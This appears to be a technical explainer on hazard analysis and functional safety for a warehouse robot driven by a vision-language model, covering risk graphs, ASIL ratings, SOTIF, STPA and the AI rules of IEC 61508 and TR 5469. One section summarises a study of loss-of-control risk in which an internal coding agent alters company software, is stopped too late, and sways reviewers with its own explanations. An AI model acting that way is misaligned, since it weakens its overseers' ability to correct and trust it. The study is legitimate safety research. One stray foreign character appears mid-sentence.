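According to IFA, F2 applies when people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes or spend more than a twentieth of the operating time there. For P, DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) lists five factors from that edition. P2 applies if the hazard arises too fast, there is no room to get away, or people can't perceive the hazard. The other two factors, untrained users and complicated operation, justify P2 only in combination with other unfavourable factors.

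An assessor may count on only physical means of escape, not the control system, because that system may be what has failed. IFA gives the example of rollers that can't trap the operator's hand while they turn in their normal direction, but may draw it in if a control fault reverses them. The robot's manufacturer therefore can't choose P1 on the grounds that the model usually slows down near people.

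The manufacturer may lower the result only if a hazardous event is improbable, and then by one level, but has to justify and document this. Otherwise, as DGUV explains, the assessor assumes that the event will occur. The earlier edition listed reliability data and the accident history of comparable machines as possible grounds. A robot with a new vision-language model has little of either, so the assessor should assume that the model will eventually command the dangerous movement.

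### Rating the warehouse robot

The following illustrative ratings assume that the loaded base weighs 400 kilograms, people come within reach of the arm about ten times an hour, and somebody stands under or beside a raised crate about twice an hour, for half a minute each time.

| Hazardous event | S | F | P | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The base drives into someone in the aisle | S2 | F2 | P1 | PL d |
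| The arm swings into someone's head | S2 | F2 | P2 | PL e |
| The gripper drops a crate on someone | S2 | F1 | P2 | PL d |
| The robot hands over a heat sealer that is still hot | S1 | F1 | P2 | PL b |
| The robot blocks an emergency exit during a fire | S2 | F1 | P2 | PL d |

The base gets P1 because it moves at walking pace and the aisles are wide enough for people to step aside. In narrow aisles it would get P2 and need PL e. The heat sealer, a tool for closing plastic bags, gets P2 because nobody can see that it is hot. A knife handed over blade first would get P1, and therefore PL a, because people can see the blade.

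The blocked exit is hard to deal with because the robot causes it by standing still, which is usually its safe state. The scanner may even cause the blockage by stopping the robot there when people run towards the door. A better measure is to keep the robot's routes away from the exit. Since fires are rare, the manufacturer may also be able to justify lowering the required performance level for this event to PL c.

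Now the company has the robot fetch solvent drums and hold them while a worker opens them and fills smaller bottles. The worker spends half an hour of each eight-hour shift beside a raised drum. This is more than a twentieth of the shift (24 minutes), so the exposure changes from F1 to F2.

| Hazardous event | Crates only | With solvent drums | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base drives into someone | PL d | PL d | Same speed, same aisles |
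| Arm swings into someone's head | PL e | PL e | Already the highest level |
| Gripper drops its load on someone | PL d | PL e | Longer exposure |
| Robot hands over a hot tool | PL b | PL b | Same tool, same way of handing it over |
| Robot blocks an exit during a fire | PL c, after the reduction | PL d | Fire is no longer improbable |
| Robot sets an open drum beside a heater | Did not occur | PL e | New event with severe, hard-to-avoid harm |

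The new job raises two ratings and adds a hazardous event that the scanner does not protect against. Removing the heater would be easier than building a PL e safety function for it.

The graph also doesn't show the full increase, because the arm was already at PL e and S2 covers both a severed finger and a fire that kills ten people. An assessor therefore needs to consider the number of people at risk separately.

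### From the rating to a safety function

For the falling drum, the safety goal might be that the gripper never opens while it holds a raised load near a person. According to DGUV, ISO 13849-1 now requires the specification of the safety function that achieves such a goal to include the triggering event, the reaction, the permitted response time, the operating modes and the behaviour when the power fails. A spring that holds the gripper closed would keep it from dropping the drum when the scanner cuts the power.

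The way an engineer words the function also affects how hard it is to achieve. IFA describes a machine on which opening a guard door stops five drives. If the function covers all five, their failure rates add up, and the total may be too high for the required level. If only two can hurt a person at that door, the function should cover only those two. On the robot, "stop the arm when someone is within reach" is easier to achieve than "stop everything".

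The level applies only to the robot's safety function. If the vision-language model were the only thing keeping the arm away from people, it would have to meet PL e itself.

If the developer relies on a trained network for protection, the assessment also determines what data are needed. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 gives four criteria: the data have to cover every safety-relevant scenario, include all its reasonable variations, and contain enough diverse examples, and the network's answers have to stay stable under small changes. For the robot, the scenario "worker kneeling at the lowest shelf" would need pictures with different clothes, lighting and angles. Retraining for one hazard can disturb how the network handles another, so engineers can't check each measure separately, as they usually can in ordinary software.

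### The ISO 26262 table

Carmakers rate severity, exposure and controllability. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, reproduce the classes from the 2011 edition of ISO 26262:

- S1 means light or moderate injuries, S2 severe injuries that people will probably survive, and S3 injuries that may well be fatal.
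- E1 means a situation that most drivers meet less than once a year, E2 a few times a year, E3 once a month or more, and E4 on almost every drive.
- C1 means that at least 99 percent of drivers or other people involved can usually avoid the harm, C2 at least 90 percent, and C3 fewer than that.

Each scale also has a class 0, which needs no ASIL. In the table, QM (quality management) means that the normal development process is enough.

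| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

The table is equivalent to adding the three class numbers. A sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C, 10 gives D, and anything lower gives QM. If a car accelerates by itself while a pedestrian is crossing in front of it, a plausible rating is S3, E4 and C2, which gives ASIL C. On an empty straight road, the same malfunction might be rated S1, E4 and C1, which gives QM. The malfunction gets the highest level that any of its situations requires.

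Controllability becomes harder to rate without a driver. A passenger in a car with no pedals can't brake, so only the people outside can avoid the harm. The controllability class also looks more exact than it usually is. To show with 95 percent confidence that 99 percent of people can avoid a collision, one would need about 300 test subjects who all succeed. In practice, experts mostly estimate the class.

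### How far assessors agree

Khastgir and colleagues tested this with twelve experts from Europe and North America, eight of whom were functional safety specialists who had taken part in ISO 26262 committee discussions. In three groups of four, the experts rated two hazardous events for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 kilometres per hour and no steering wheel: driving into a pedestrian or cyclist, and braking without reason. They worked in four 25-minute rounds, and the organisers mixed the groups after the first and third.

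In the first round, the three groups rated the collision ASIL A, B and C. In the second, two groups chose ASIL C and the third chose QM, which means no special safety requirements. All three had rated the severity S3, so by the rule above, the group that chose QM must have considered the situation rare or the pod easy to avoid. The organisers had expected everyone to rate exposure E4, but for this event the exposure ratings varied more than those for severity or controllability.

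Before the third round, the experts received rules for deriving severity and controllability from speeds, distances and braking power. The groups still gave three different ratings for each event. In the last round, all three groups rated the unexplained braking ASIL A, but one had rated the injuries as more severe than the other two groups did, and other differences in the ratings offset this. Their ratings for the collision still differed by up to two levels.

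Three groups and two events are too few to say how often experts disagree, and 25 minutes is short for such a discussion. But the gap between QM and ASIL C is large enough to change an entire development project. Wu and colleagues report better agreement, about 90 percent between two engineers, but the two had trained together on the definitions and were reviewing existing ratings. It is easier to agree with an existing rating than to arrive at the same one independently.

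Some of the disagreement comes from the standards. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work beside people, contains conflicting definitions of contact between human and robot. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, applied the different readings to four commercial robots and showed that they can lead to different assessments of the same collision. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) claims that people also read ISO 13849-1 with subjective bias, but offers no measurements. The search for hazards also depends on who does it. Kemmann (2015), in *SAHARA*, described the automotive procedure as unstructured and reliant on creativity techniques and the experts' experience.

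Costs may also influence the result. Khastgir and colleagues point out that higher levels make development much more expensive, which gives carmakers a reason to prefer lower ones. They consider a second, independent team too slow and costly for the car industry. For the warehouse robot, a cheaper remedy is to have the scanner record how often people come within reach of the arm, which settles the choice between F1 and F2. If two assessors disagree about P, which the scanner can't measure, the manufacturer can use P2 and accept a level one higher.

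### Orders that nobody has listed

All of these methods require a list of the robot's functions. For a robot that takes spoken orders, that list is open-ended. A robot with six basic actions, 50 kinds of object and 20 places has 6,000 possible steps and about 8 × 10¹⁸ possible five-step plans. *Using Behavior Trees in Risk Assessment* notes that the standards lack guidance for assessing intelligent, collaborative robots. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that much remains to be studied about how to reduce risks before an incident occurs in robots with foundation models.

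One solution is to apply the guide words to the six actions that the motion controller accepts, regardless of the order that triggered them. Another is to start from the sources of harm. A warehouse contains a limited number of things that can hurt people, such as heavy loads, sharp edges, hot surfaces and chemicals. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) takes this approach for robots controlled by language models. Following ISO 12100, it traces how a hazard becomes a hazardous situation once a person is exposed to it, and records each hazard's type, source and severity. The assessor can then ask which of the robot's actions could bring people and hazards together, without having to predict the orders.

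This works only for objects and places that the assessor knows about. The software that enforces the list of permitted orders can refuse everything else, but it has to identify the objects and places correctly. If a crate labelled "towels" contains bottles of acid, the software will allow a permitted order for towels even though the assessor did not consider the hazard from the acid.

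## How are hazards analysed when no component has failed?

A robot can seriously injure a worker by bringing them a crate of acid labelled "towels", even when its cameras, model and motors all work as designed. Analysts using fault trees and FMEA tend to miss such cases because these methods focus mainly on component failures.

Accidents in which no component fails are older than AI. INCOSE, the international association of systems engineers, describes a spacecraft with sensitive sensors on its legs, so that the software could cut the engines on touchdown. The legs shook as they unfolded, the sensors sent a touchdown signal, and the software cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors had registered a real movement, and the software had followed its requirements, which did not mention false signals from the unfolding legs. Engineers had also started the software earlier than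 intended, to spread the processor's load more evenly.

### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

The car industry has a separate standard for hazards that arise when no component has failed. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which are either gaps in the specification or limits of performance. The specification has a gap if it has no rule against the robot handing over a box cutter with its blade out. If the rule exists but the cameras cannot make out a thin black blade against a black glove, the problem is a limit of performance.

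A functional insufficiency can go unnoticed for years until a triggering condition turns it into hazardous behaviour. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) traces this process from one component to the whole vehicle. For the robot, the triggering condition could be low sun through the loading door. The model recognises people poorly against bright light, so it does not detect the worker at the packing table, and the arm swings across the table. The same sun may dazzle the worker, who then steps aside too late. *STEAM & MoSAFE* covers this case, since a triggering condition can also make hazardous behaviour harder to control.

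ISO 26262 does not adequately address the functional insufficiencies of AI components, according to *STEAM & MoSAFE*, but ISO 21448 explicitly includes them. Both standards apply only to road vehicles, but their concepts also fit the robot. ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025, so its details may change.

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticises the standard's definitions as circular because they explain hazardous behaviour by functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, but define both in terms of hazardous behaviour. Engineers therefore have to decide which behaviour is hazardous before they can look for the insufficiencies that cause it.

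### The four areas of scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For the robot handing something to a worker, the areas might contain the following.

| Area | Scenario | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | A worker takes a light box with both hands |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | A worker with wet gloves takes a heavy crate |
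| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | A worker's lanyard catches in the gripper |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | A worker takes a box while wearing a party hat |

The scenarios in the last two rows are unknown only in the sense that the developers had not thought of them when they began, since writing a scenario down makes it known.

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that developers have to evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios (area 2) explicitly, and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones (area 3) is low enough. For the wet gloves, they might add a rubber grip to the crates or have the robot set heavy crates on the table. If this works, the scenario moves from area 2 to area 1. Developers search for area 3 scenarios through analysis, simulation and trial runs. When a trial reveals the lanyard, that scenario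 moves to area 2 and the developers can deal with it.

The size of an area represents the number of scenarios, not their risk, which depends on how often they occur and how severe the harm is. Suppose the developers remove 99 hazardous scenarios that each occur once in ten years, but miss one that occurs every week. They have removed 99 percent of the hazardous scenarios but only about 16 percent of the hazardous events, roughly 10 out of 62 a year.

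The search continues after the product's release. The standard's published table of contents lists a chapter on the operation phase, with topics to observe and a process for resolving problems. For a robot with a trained model, this phase also includes updates, and the developers have to check area 1 again after each one.

### STPA on the command "hand over the object"

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards that arise from how parts work together. It treats safety as a control problem. Nancy Leveson developed it at MIT from her accident model, STAMP, and *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to apply it to real systems. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists flawed assumptions, missing requirements and interactions between systems among the causes STPA can reveal.

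The command "hand over the object" is a good test because it conflicts with the scanner, which stops the arm before anyone is close enough to take a crate from it. Suppose the manufacturer therefore makes the command switch on a handover mode, in which the scanner lets the arm move slowly close to a person.

The analysis starts with the losses that people want to prevent. Here these are injury to a person and damage to goods or the building. The analysts then name the states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. STPA calls such a state a hazard, although in IEC terms the hazard would be the blade or the heavy crate itself. Three states matter for the handover:

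- H1: A sharp or hot object touches a person.
- H2: The robot lets go of a load that nobody is holding.
- H3: The arm moves fast near a person.

Turning each state round gives a safety constraint. H2 becomes "the robot must not let go of a load unless something else supports it".

The analysts then draw the control structure, showing which people and machines give commands, which receive them, and what information comes back.

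| Controller | Commands | Information that comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Model updates and the list of permitted actions | Reports from warehouses |
| Worker | Spoken orders to the vision-language model | The sight of the arm and the robot's spoken reply |
| Vision-language model | Steps for the motion controller, such as "hand over the object" | Camera pictures and notice that a step is finished |
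| Motion controller | Motor commands to the arm and gripper | Joint positions, grip pressure and weight at the wrist |
| Scanner's controller | Cutting the power | Distance to the nearest person or object |

The table already shows a gap in the feedback to the vision-language model. The model decides when to hand over the crate, but the weight measured at the wrist goes only to the motion controller, so the model has to infer from images alone whether the worker is holding the crate.

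The analysts then ask when each command would be unsafe. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, gives four types of unsafe control action.

| Type | When "hand over the object" leads to a hazardous state |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The worker has taken hold and steps back, but the scanner is still in normal mode and cuts the power. The gripper stays closed and a hot tool swings against the worker's arm (H1) |
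| Given when unsafe | The object is a box cutter with its blade out (H1) |
| Too early or too late | The gripper opens before the worker has a firm hold (H2) |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Handover mode stays on after the handover, and the arm starts its next job while the scanner tolerates people nearby (H3) |

An analyst who considers only the gripper could easily overlook the last row. H3 occurs only if the motion controller also returns to normal speed while the scanner is still in handover mode. Both components could meet their own specifications when this happens if nobody specified which must switch back first.

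*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) lists five parts of a complete unsafe control action: the source, the type, the command, the context and the hazard. An example is "the vision-language model gives the command to hand over the object while the cutter's blade is out (H1)". The context matters most because the same command is harmless when the blade is in.

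In the last step, the analysts use causal scenarios, which the handbook calls loss scenarios, to identify what could cause each unsafe control action. A common cause is a controller's wrong belief about the thing it controls. Every controller acts on some picture of that thing. STPA calls this picture the process model, and *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) also labels it "beliefs". The term includes both a thermostat's stored temperature and a worker's idea of what the robot is about to do. In the spacecraft example, the false belief was that the craft had landed.

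Suppose the manufacturer closes the gap in the control structure by sending the weight measured by the scale at the robot's wrist to the vision-language model. The robot is holding a 14-kilogram crate at the edge of the packing table when a worker puts both hands on it to straighten the label. The crate rests on the edge for a moment, so the measured weight falls. The model infers from the two hands in the pictures and the lower weight that the worker has taken the crate, and it commands the gripper to open. The crate tips over the edge and falls on the worker's feet, although the camera, scale and gripper all worked.

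A better image recogniser would hardly help, because the hands really were on the crate. The manufacturer could instead fit a release button on the gripper, so that the worker rather than the model controls when it opens. More simply, the robot could set everything heavier than 5 kilograms down on the table, so that nobody has to take it from the gripper.

Another cause is an ambiguous instruction. Suppose two box cutters lie on the table, one closed and one with its blade out. A worker facing the robot says "hand me the one on the left", meaning the closed one. The robot uses its own left, which is the worker's right, and picks the open cutter. In ISO 21448 terms, the specification is insufficient because it does not define whose left the robot should use, and the triggering condition is a worker who faces the robot.

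More accurate speech recognition wouldn't remove this cause, because the model recognised every word correctly. The robot could name the object and wait for a "yes", but a busy worker may say "yes" without listening. A rule that the robot never hands over an open blade is safe under both readings, provided the robot can recognise the blade.

STPA also covers ordinary faults. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German paper on finding triggering conditions with STPA, started with 103 causal scenarios. Only 55 could involve triggering conditions as ISO 21448 defines them. The rest mostly concerned faults in control units or communication networks, which ISO 26262 covers. A carmaker can therefore use one analysis for both standards, but has to sort the results by standard.

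### What changes with a foundation model

In the examples so far, a controller misread a signal, but a vision-language model can also act on a fact that no signal supplied. If a worker asks for an empty drum, the model may write "the drum by the door is empty" into its plan, although no camera can see into the drum. An analyst who checks only the sensors will miss such invented facts. It helps to list the facts each command depends on, along with the sensor or record that supplies each one. If "the drum is empty" has no source, the robot must not rely on it.

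The wording of an order is also part of the context. "Hand me the cutter" and "quick, I need that cutter" may produce different plans even if the objects and people are in the same places. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025) warns that the probabilistic outputs of language models may unpredictably violate safety constraints in different environments. Testers therefore have to try several phrasings of the order for each unsafe control action, and test each phrasing more than once.

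People also leave out constraints that they take for granted. For example, someone who asks a robot for a crate does not add that the robot must not carry it over the head of a person kneeling nearby. *ARGOS* (2026) presents a method for deriving safety requirements for robots. It criticises existing automated hazard analyses for starting from a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift". Its method instead works from attributes, which can reveal hazards that arise only from a combination of factors.

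For the handover, the attributes might be "sharp", "hot" or "heavy" for the object, "hands full" or "kneeling" for the person, and "on a ramp" for the place. With ten attributes for objects, eight for people and five for places, there are 400 ways to combine one of each. A team can review these in a few days, but the review still depends on somebody having thought of the right attributes.

Calls to other programs are another source of hazards. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that manages a calendar and can list events, change them and send e-mails. A user enters a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why, which reveals the appointment. All three tools work, and each call makes sense on its own.

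Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA to this agent. They identified the people affected and what these people value, such as privacy and timely notice, and treated the opposite of each value as a loss. They derived requirements from these losses, then exact rules about data flow and the order of calls. One rule keeps event details from people who are not attending, and another requires an e-mail to every attendee after each change. They modelled the agent in Alloy, a language for checking logical models, and had the checker search all sequences of calls up to a fixed length. It quickly found leaks without the rules but none once they were added, and the rules still allowed harmless sequences.

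These are preliminary results from a model of a small agent, and the proof depends on correct labels. If somebody labels the medical appointment as public, the rules allow the leak. A privacy leak isn't harm as the IEC defines it, but the approach also applies to the robot. If the model can look up a drum's contents, unlock the solvent store and command a handover, a rule can require it to look up the contents before unlocking the store. How well such rules work in a running system is a separate question from how engineers find them.

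If the vision-language model runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier may update it without notice, which can make the whole analysis out of date even though the robot has not changed. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 warns that continuous improvement of a model undermines its verification, because its behaviour gradually moves away from what the engineers tested. The control structure should therefore include the supplier, and the manufacturer should keep the model at a fixed version and repeat the affected parts of the analysis before changing it.

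### STPA on an AI company

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, extended the analysis from the model to the company around it. They examined a coding agent that a fictional AI developer uses internally and that can change the company's own software. They reconstructed the developer's safeguards from public documents.

In their STPA, the safety team can stop an instance of the agent, and the unsafe control action is stopping it too late, after it has already produced harmful output. The analysis gives two causes: the team recognises the danger but takes too long to get a decision through the organisation, or the warning is delayed on its way to the team. Either delay can happen without anyone making a mistake or any component failing. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025)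 likewise points out that a loss can occur while every component in the control loop operates properly.

Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method, STECA, to check whether published safety frameworks describe complete control loops. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. For example, the documents name someone who can extend an agent's deployment, but nobody who can restrict it. Such a person may exist, but outsiders cannot tell from the documents.

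The third method, FRAM, examines how ordinary variations in work can add up to an accident. It produced four results. First, a model update can change behaviour from one day to the next while the monitoring is still set up for the old model. Second, reviewers who read the agent's explanation before or alongside its code can end up confirming the explanation instead of judging the code. Third, the controls can all loosen under the same pressures. Fourth, the tests can increasingly reflect the agent's own earlier work.

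The review problem applies to the warehouse. If the robot shows a worker its plan with the sentence "the crate contains towels", the worker will probably check the plan against the sentence rather than the crate. However, Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data and state that they have not confirmed that any of these patterns occurs in practice.

### Language models as hazard analysts

STPA is laborious. Ten controllers with five commands each give 200 combinations of command and type of unsafe control action to check, before anyone looks for causes. Several research groups have therefore tried using language models for part of the work.

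In an early experiment reported in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked ChatGPT 78 questions about three versions of a water heater. Each question asked whether a particular command could make the water dangerously hot if, for instance, it was given too early. The two researchers, both experienced users of STPA, rated every word of the answers. They found something correct and useful in 64 percent of the answers. Of all the words, 36 percent were correct and useful, 37 percent correct but useless, and 27 percent wrong. The share of wrong words rose from 11 percent for the simplest heater to 36 percent for the most complicated. The experiment had no comparison group, so it does not show whether the answers helped anyone find more hazards.

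Qi and colleagues compared ChatGPT's analyses of an automatic emergency brake and an electricity network with published human analyses. When ChatGPT did the whole analysis from a single instruction, it missed some of the unsafe control actions that the human analysts had found. When people led it through the steps, it found all of these and some new ones, and it did best when experts also reviewed each answer before asking the next question. Two independent expert teams checked the results. Because the best results involved additional expert work, the whole improvement can't be attributed to ChatGPT.

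They also tested how the wording of the request affects the results, using 38 commands from the electricity network. Naming the parts of an unsafe control action in the request raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points over an unstructured request. But it produced on average 1.5 fewer correct unsafe control actions per command than a general but well-structured request. In hazard analysis, these omissions matter more than the gain in accuracy, because an engineer can delete a wrong item but may never notice a missing one.

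Later systems leave more of the structure to ordinary software or people. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) uses language models for the unsafe control actions and causal scenarios, to speed up human engineers' work. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety engineering support through generative AI and large language models* describes trials on a robot arm that works with a person to assemble products. The institute reports that generative AI made the hazard analysis more efficient and thorough, but gives no figures and considers the technology "not yet reliable enough" to work independently.

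In the most informative recent test, Wu and colleagues gave nine language models, including GPT-5.5, 1,000 cases from their collection of car hazards. Certified functional safety engineers supplied the reference answers. With three worked examples in the request, all nine models scored above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1 for naming the people at risk. No model scored above 0.2 for describing the chain of events leading to the accident. Wu and colleagues call the models' hazard descriptions plausible, but the models tended to leave out details such as a downhill road or the distance to the next car.

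Another language model gave these scores. Wu and colleagues compared its scores for 180 outputs with those given by certified engineers and found close agreement.

The models rated the risk poorly. Wu and colleagues measured this with the macro-F1 score, which weights rare and common levels equally and equals 1 for perfect answers. The best model scored 0.261 for the ASIL. In one case, a pedestrian crosses 33 metres ahead of a car that is already slowing down. The engineers rated the situation easy to control, which gives ASIL B, but a model rated it hardly controllable and arrived at ASIL D.

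When the models were asked to write out their reasoning, the share of cases with a real ASIL that they rated QM rose from 14.9 to 41.0 percent. An engineer who expects the models to err on the side of caution would therefore often be wrong. Simple rules that Wu and colleagues wrote for comparison rated controllability better than 13 of the 18 combinations of model and request style. Wu and colleagues did not test engineers under the same conditions, and the experts in Khastgir's experiment also disagreed about the ASIL.

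Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, applied STPA to the analysis tool itself. Such a tool can cite a safety standard that doesn't exist, write an untestable constraint such as "the system should be safe", or fail to record which model produced which result. In their own tool, ordinary software creates an empty field for every combination of controller, command and type. The language model has to fill each field or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't omit a combination by accident.

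When the tool analysed its own design, a pair of strong models recovered 18 of 21 principles for good analyses and all 8 principles for running the tool safely. A weaker pair recovered 12 of the analysis principles and 3 of the safety principles. A program counted these by searching the text for matching words, which checks whether the models mentioned a principle but not whether they applied it correctly. An earlier, more favourable result disappeared when Tetteh and colleagues repeated the experiment under fixed conditions.

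On this evidence, an engineer can use a language model to look for hazards a team has overlooked. For the robot's handover, it might suggest the lanyard or the wet gloves. The engineer should not let the model choose the integrity level or decide that a hazard is not worth pursuing.

### Completeness, judgement and probability

Critics object that nobody can show that an STPA is complete. The table of four types ensures that analysts consider every type for every command in the control structure, but it can't reveal a controller, command or context they没 left out, such as the supplier who updates the robot's model. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for causal scenarios, which is meant to help beginners who get stuck and to make gaps easier to find. This makes a review more systematic, but it doesn't prove that the list is complete. HAZOP and fault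 trees can't prove completeness either, which is why ISO 21448 also calls for statistical testing of unknown scenarios.

The results also depend on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different control structures from the same documents and find different hazards. They argue that the methods are meant to open such judgements to inspection rather than eliminate them. This defence is reasonable if somebody does inspect them. Two teams could analyse the handover separately and compare their tables, which takes less work than repeating a whole risk assessment. A language model can serve as an additional analyst, but its results must be compared carefully. An early version of the tool by Tetteh and colleagues reported total disagreement between two models only because they had given the same controllers different names.

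STPA's lack of probabilities is a greater obstacle for functional safety. STPA shows that the gripper might open too early, but not how often, so it cannot show that the rate of dangerous failures is low enough for a given SIL. Even ranking the results is an extension of the basic method, according to the guide from VTT, a Finnish research institute. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their hazards because estimates without operational data would give a false impression of precision.

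STPA does not estimate how often errors occur, which is reasonable for a new vision-language model because nobody knows how often it will misjudge a worker's grip. The ISO 13849 risk graph normally does not require that error rate either. The manufacturer can therefore take "the gripper opens too early" from the STPA, rate it in the graph and obtain a required performance level. To show that the finished robot achieves that level, the manufacturer still needs failure rates and tests, which STPA does not supply.

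## What do the functional safety standards allow AI to do?

The risk graph sets the required performance level for the robot's arm at PL e. The manufacturer has to decide whether a neural network may help to achieve that level or whether conventional electronics must provide all the protection. The current standards only partly settle this, because most of their software rules predate machines that rely on learned models.

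### The 2010 edition of IEC 61508

The second edition of IEC 61508 covers AI in a single row of its software tables, which grade development techniques from "highly recommended" to "not recommended" for each level from SIL 1 to SIL 4. "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" has no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and is "not recommended" at SIL 2 to SIL 4.

Developers can still use a technique that is "not recommended" if they justify it during safety planning and the assessor agrees. The row covers only fault correction, in which a program detects or predicts faults in a running system and works around them, for example by correcting the scanner's distance readings when they start to drift. A network that detects people in camera images does not correct faults, so the row does not clearly apply to it. But the network must still meet all the other software requirements, which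 are a greater obstacle.

IEC's 2010 edition of Part 3 requires developers to specify the software's safety functions before they build it. From that specification, they derive an architecture, the design of each module, and the code. They then test in the reverse order, checking each module against its design, the assembled modules against the architecture, and the finished software against the specification.

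This works well for the scanner. If the specification requires a stop when an object comes within one metre, an assessor can find the line of code that compares the distance with one metre. The developer of a person detector can specify "detect every person within three metres", but nobody can write down which combinations of pixels make up a person, so developers train a network instead. There is no module design to test against between the requirement and the network's millions of parameters, and an assessor cannot trace any single parameter to a requirement.

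Retraining a network to correct it can introduce new errors, so the earlier test results may no longer hold after any correction. TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition) lists the lack of a specification and the difficulty of separating one behaviour from another among the problems of verifying AI.

The mismatch is only partial. A developer can still specify the results a detector must achieve, such as its range, response time and the largest share of people it may overlook. The program that carries out the network's calculations is also ordinary software, which developers can specify and test in the usual way.

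### The two scales of TR 5469

TR 5469 notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and that some explicitly forbid it. The report proposes two scales to help fill this gap. The usage level describes the AI's role in relation to the safety function, and the technology class describes how far engineers can assure the technology with known methods. TR 5469 is a technical report without binding requirements, and it presents this scheme only as an example.

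| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make the function's decisions automatically | A network finds people in camera images and stops the arm |
| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system but cannot make these decisions | A network checks whether the scanner's window is dirty |
| B1 | Helps only during development, for a function that can decide automatically | A language model writes code for the scanner's controller |
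| B2 | Helps only during development, without automated decision-making by the function | A language model helps design a display that shows technicians the scanner's status |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The planning model drives towards people, so the scanner has to act more often |
| D | Is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it | A program on a separate computer counts the crates |

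Level A2 covers a wide range of risks. If the manufacturer relies on the dirt check to keep the scanner working, a missed patch of dirt can be as dangerous as a broken scanner. If technicians also clean the window every morning, the same mistake matters much less. TR 5469 therefore allows the evaluation to depend on how important the diagnosis is.

The technology classes are as follows:

- Class I: Engineers can develop and review the technology using existing functional safety standards.
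- Class II: The existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- Class III: The existing standards are not enough, and engineers know of no additional methods that would close the gap.

The class therefore depends on current knowledge as well as on the technology. An unchanged class III component could move to class II if researchers found a suitable way to verify it.

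For a class II component, the developer first chooses the properties it needs, such as stable answers in changing light. TR 5469 divides the realisation of an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, deriving knowledge from the data, and producing outputs. The developer sets methods and acceptance criteria for each stage. For a person detector, these might be a minimum number of pictures taken in dim light, a check that training has not favoured the day shift, and a limit on how many people the finished detector may miss.

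The two scales combine as follows.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Apply the existing standards | Apply the existing standards and suitable additional requirements | No sufficient properties and methods known in 2024 |
| D | Apply the existing standards | Apply the existing standards | Apply the existing standards |

The class III entry matters most for foundation models. At levels A1 to C, TR 5469 identified no set of properties and methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently. More documentation would not solve this, because the methods it would have to describe are missing.

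Levels A1 to C also allow a component to learn only during development, while level D allows it to keep learning in use. A person detector that adjusts itself to new uniforms while the robot is working therefore does not fit levels A1 to C, even if it belongs to class I. The manufacturer could instead collect pictures of the uniforms, retrain the detector, check it and release it as a new version.

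One component can contain elements of different classes. TR 5469 gives the example of a neural network that runs on C++ libraries. The libraries are in class I because engineers can review them using IEC 61508-3. The deep learning model is more likely to be in class II or III, so certifying the libraries does not show that the model is safe.

### Four classifications

The following classifications are illustrative, and a competent assessor could dispute most of them.

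| Component | Usage level | Class | Main point of dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small verified network that estimates stopping distance | A1 | I or II | Whether a proof about the finished network makes up for how it came about |
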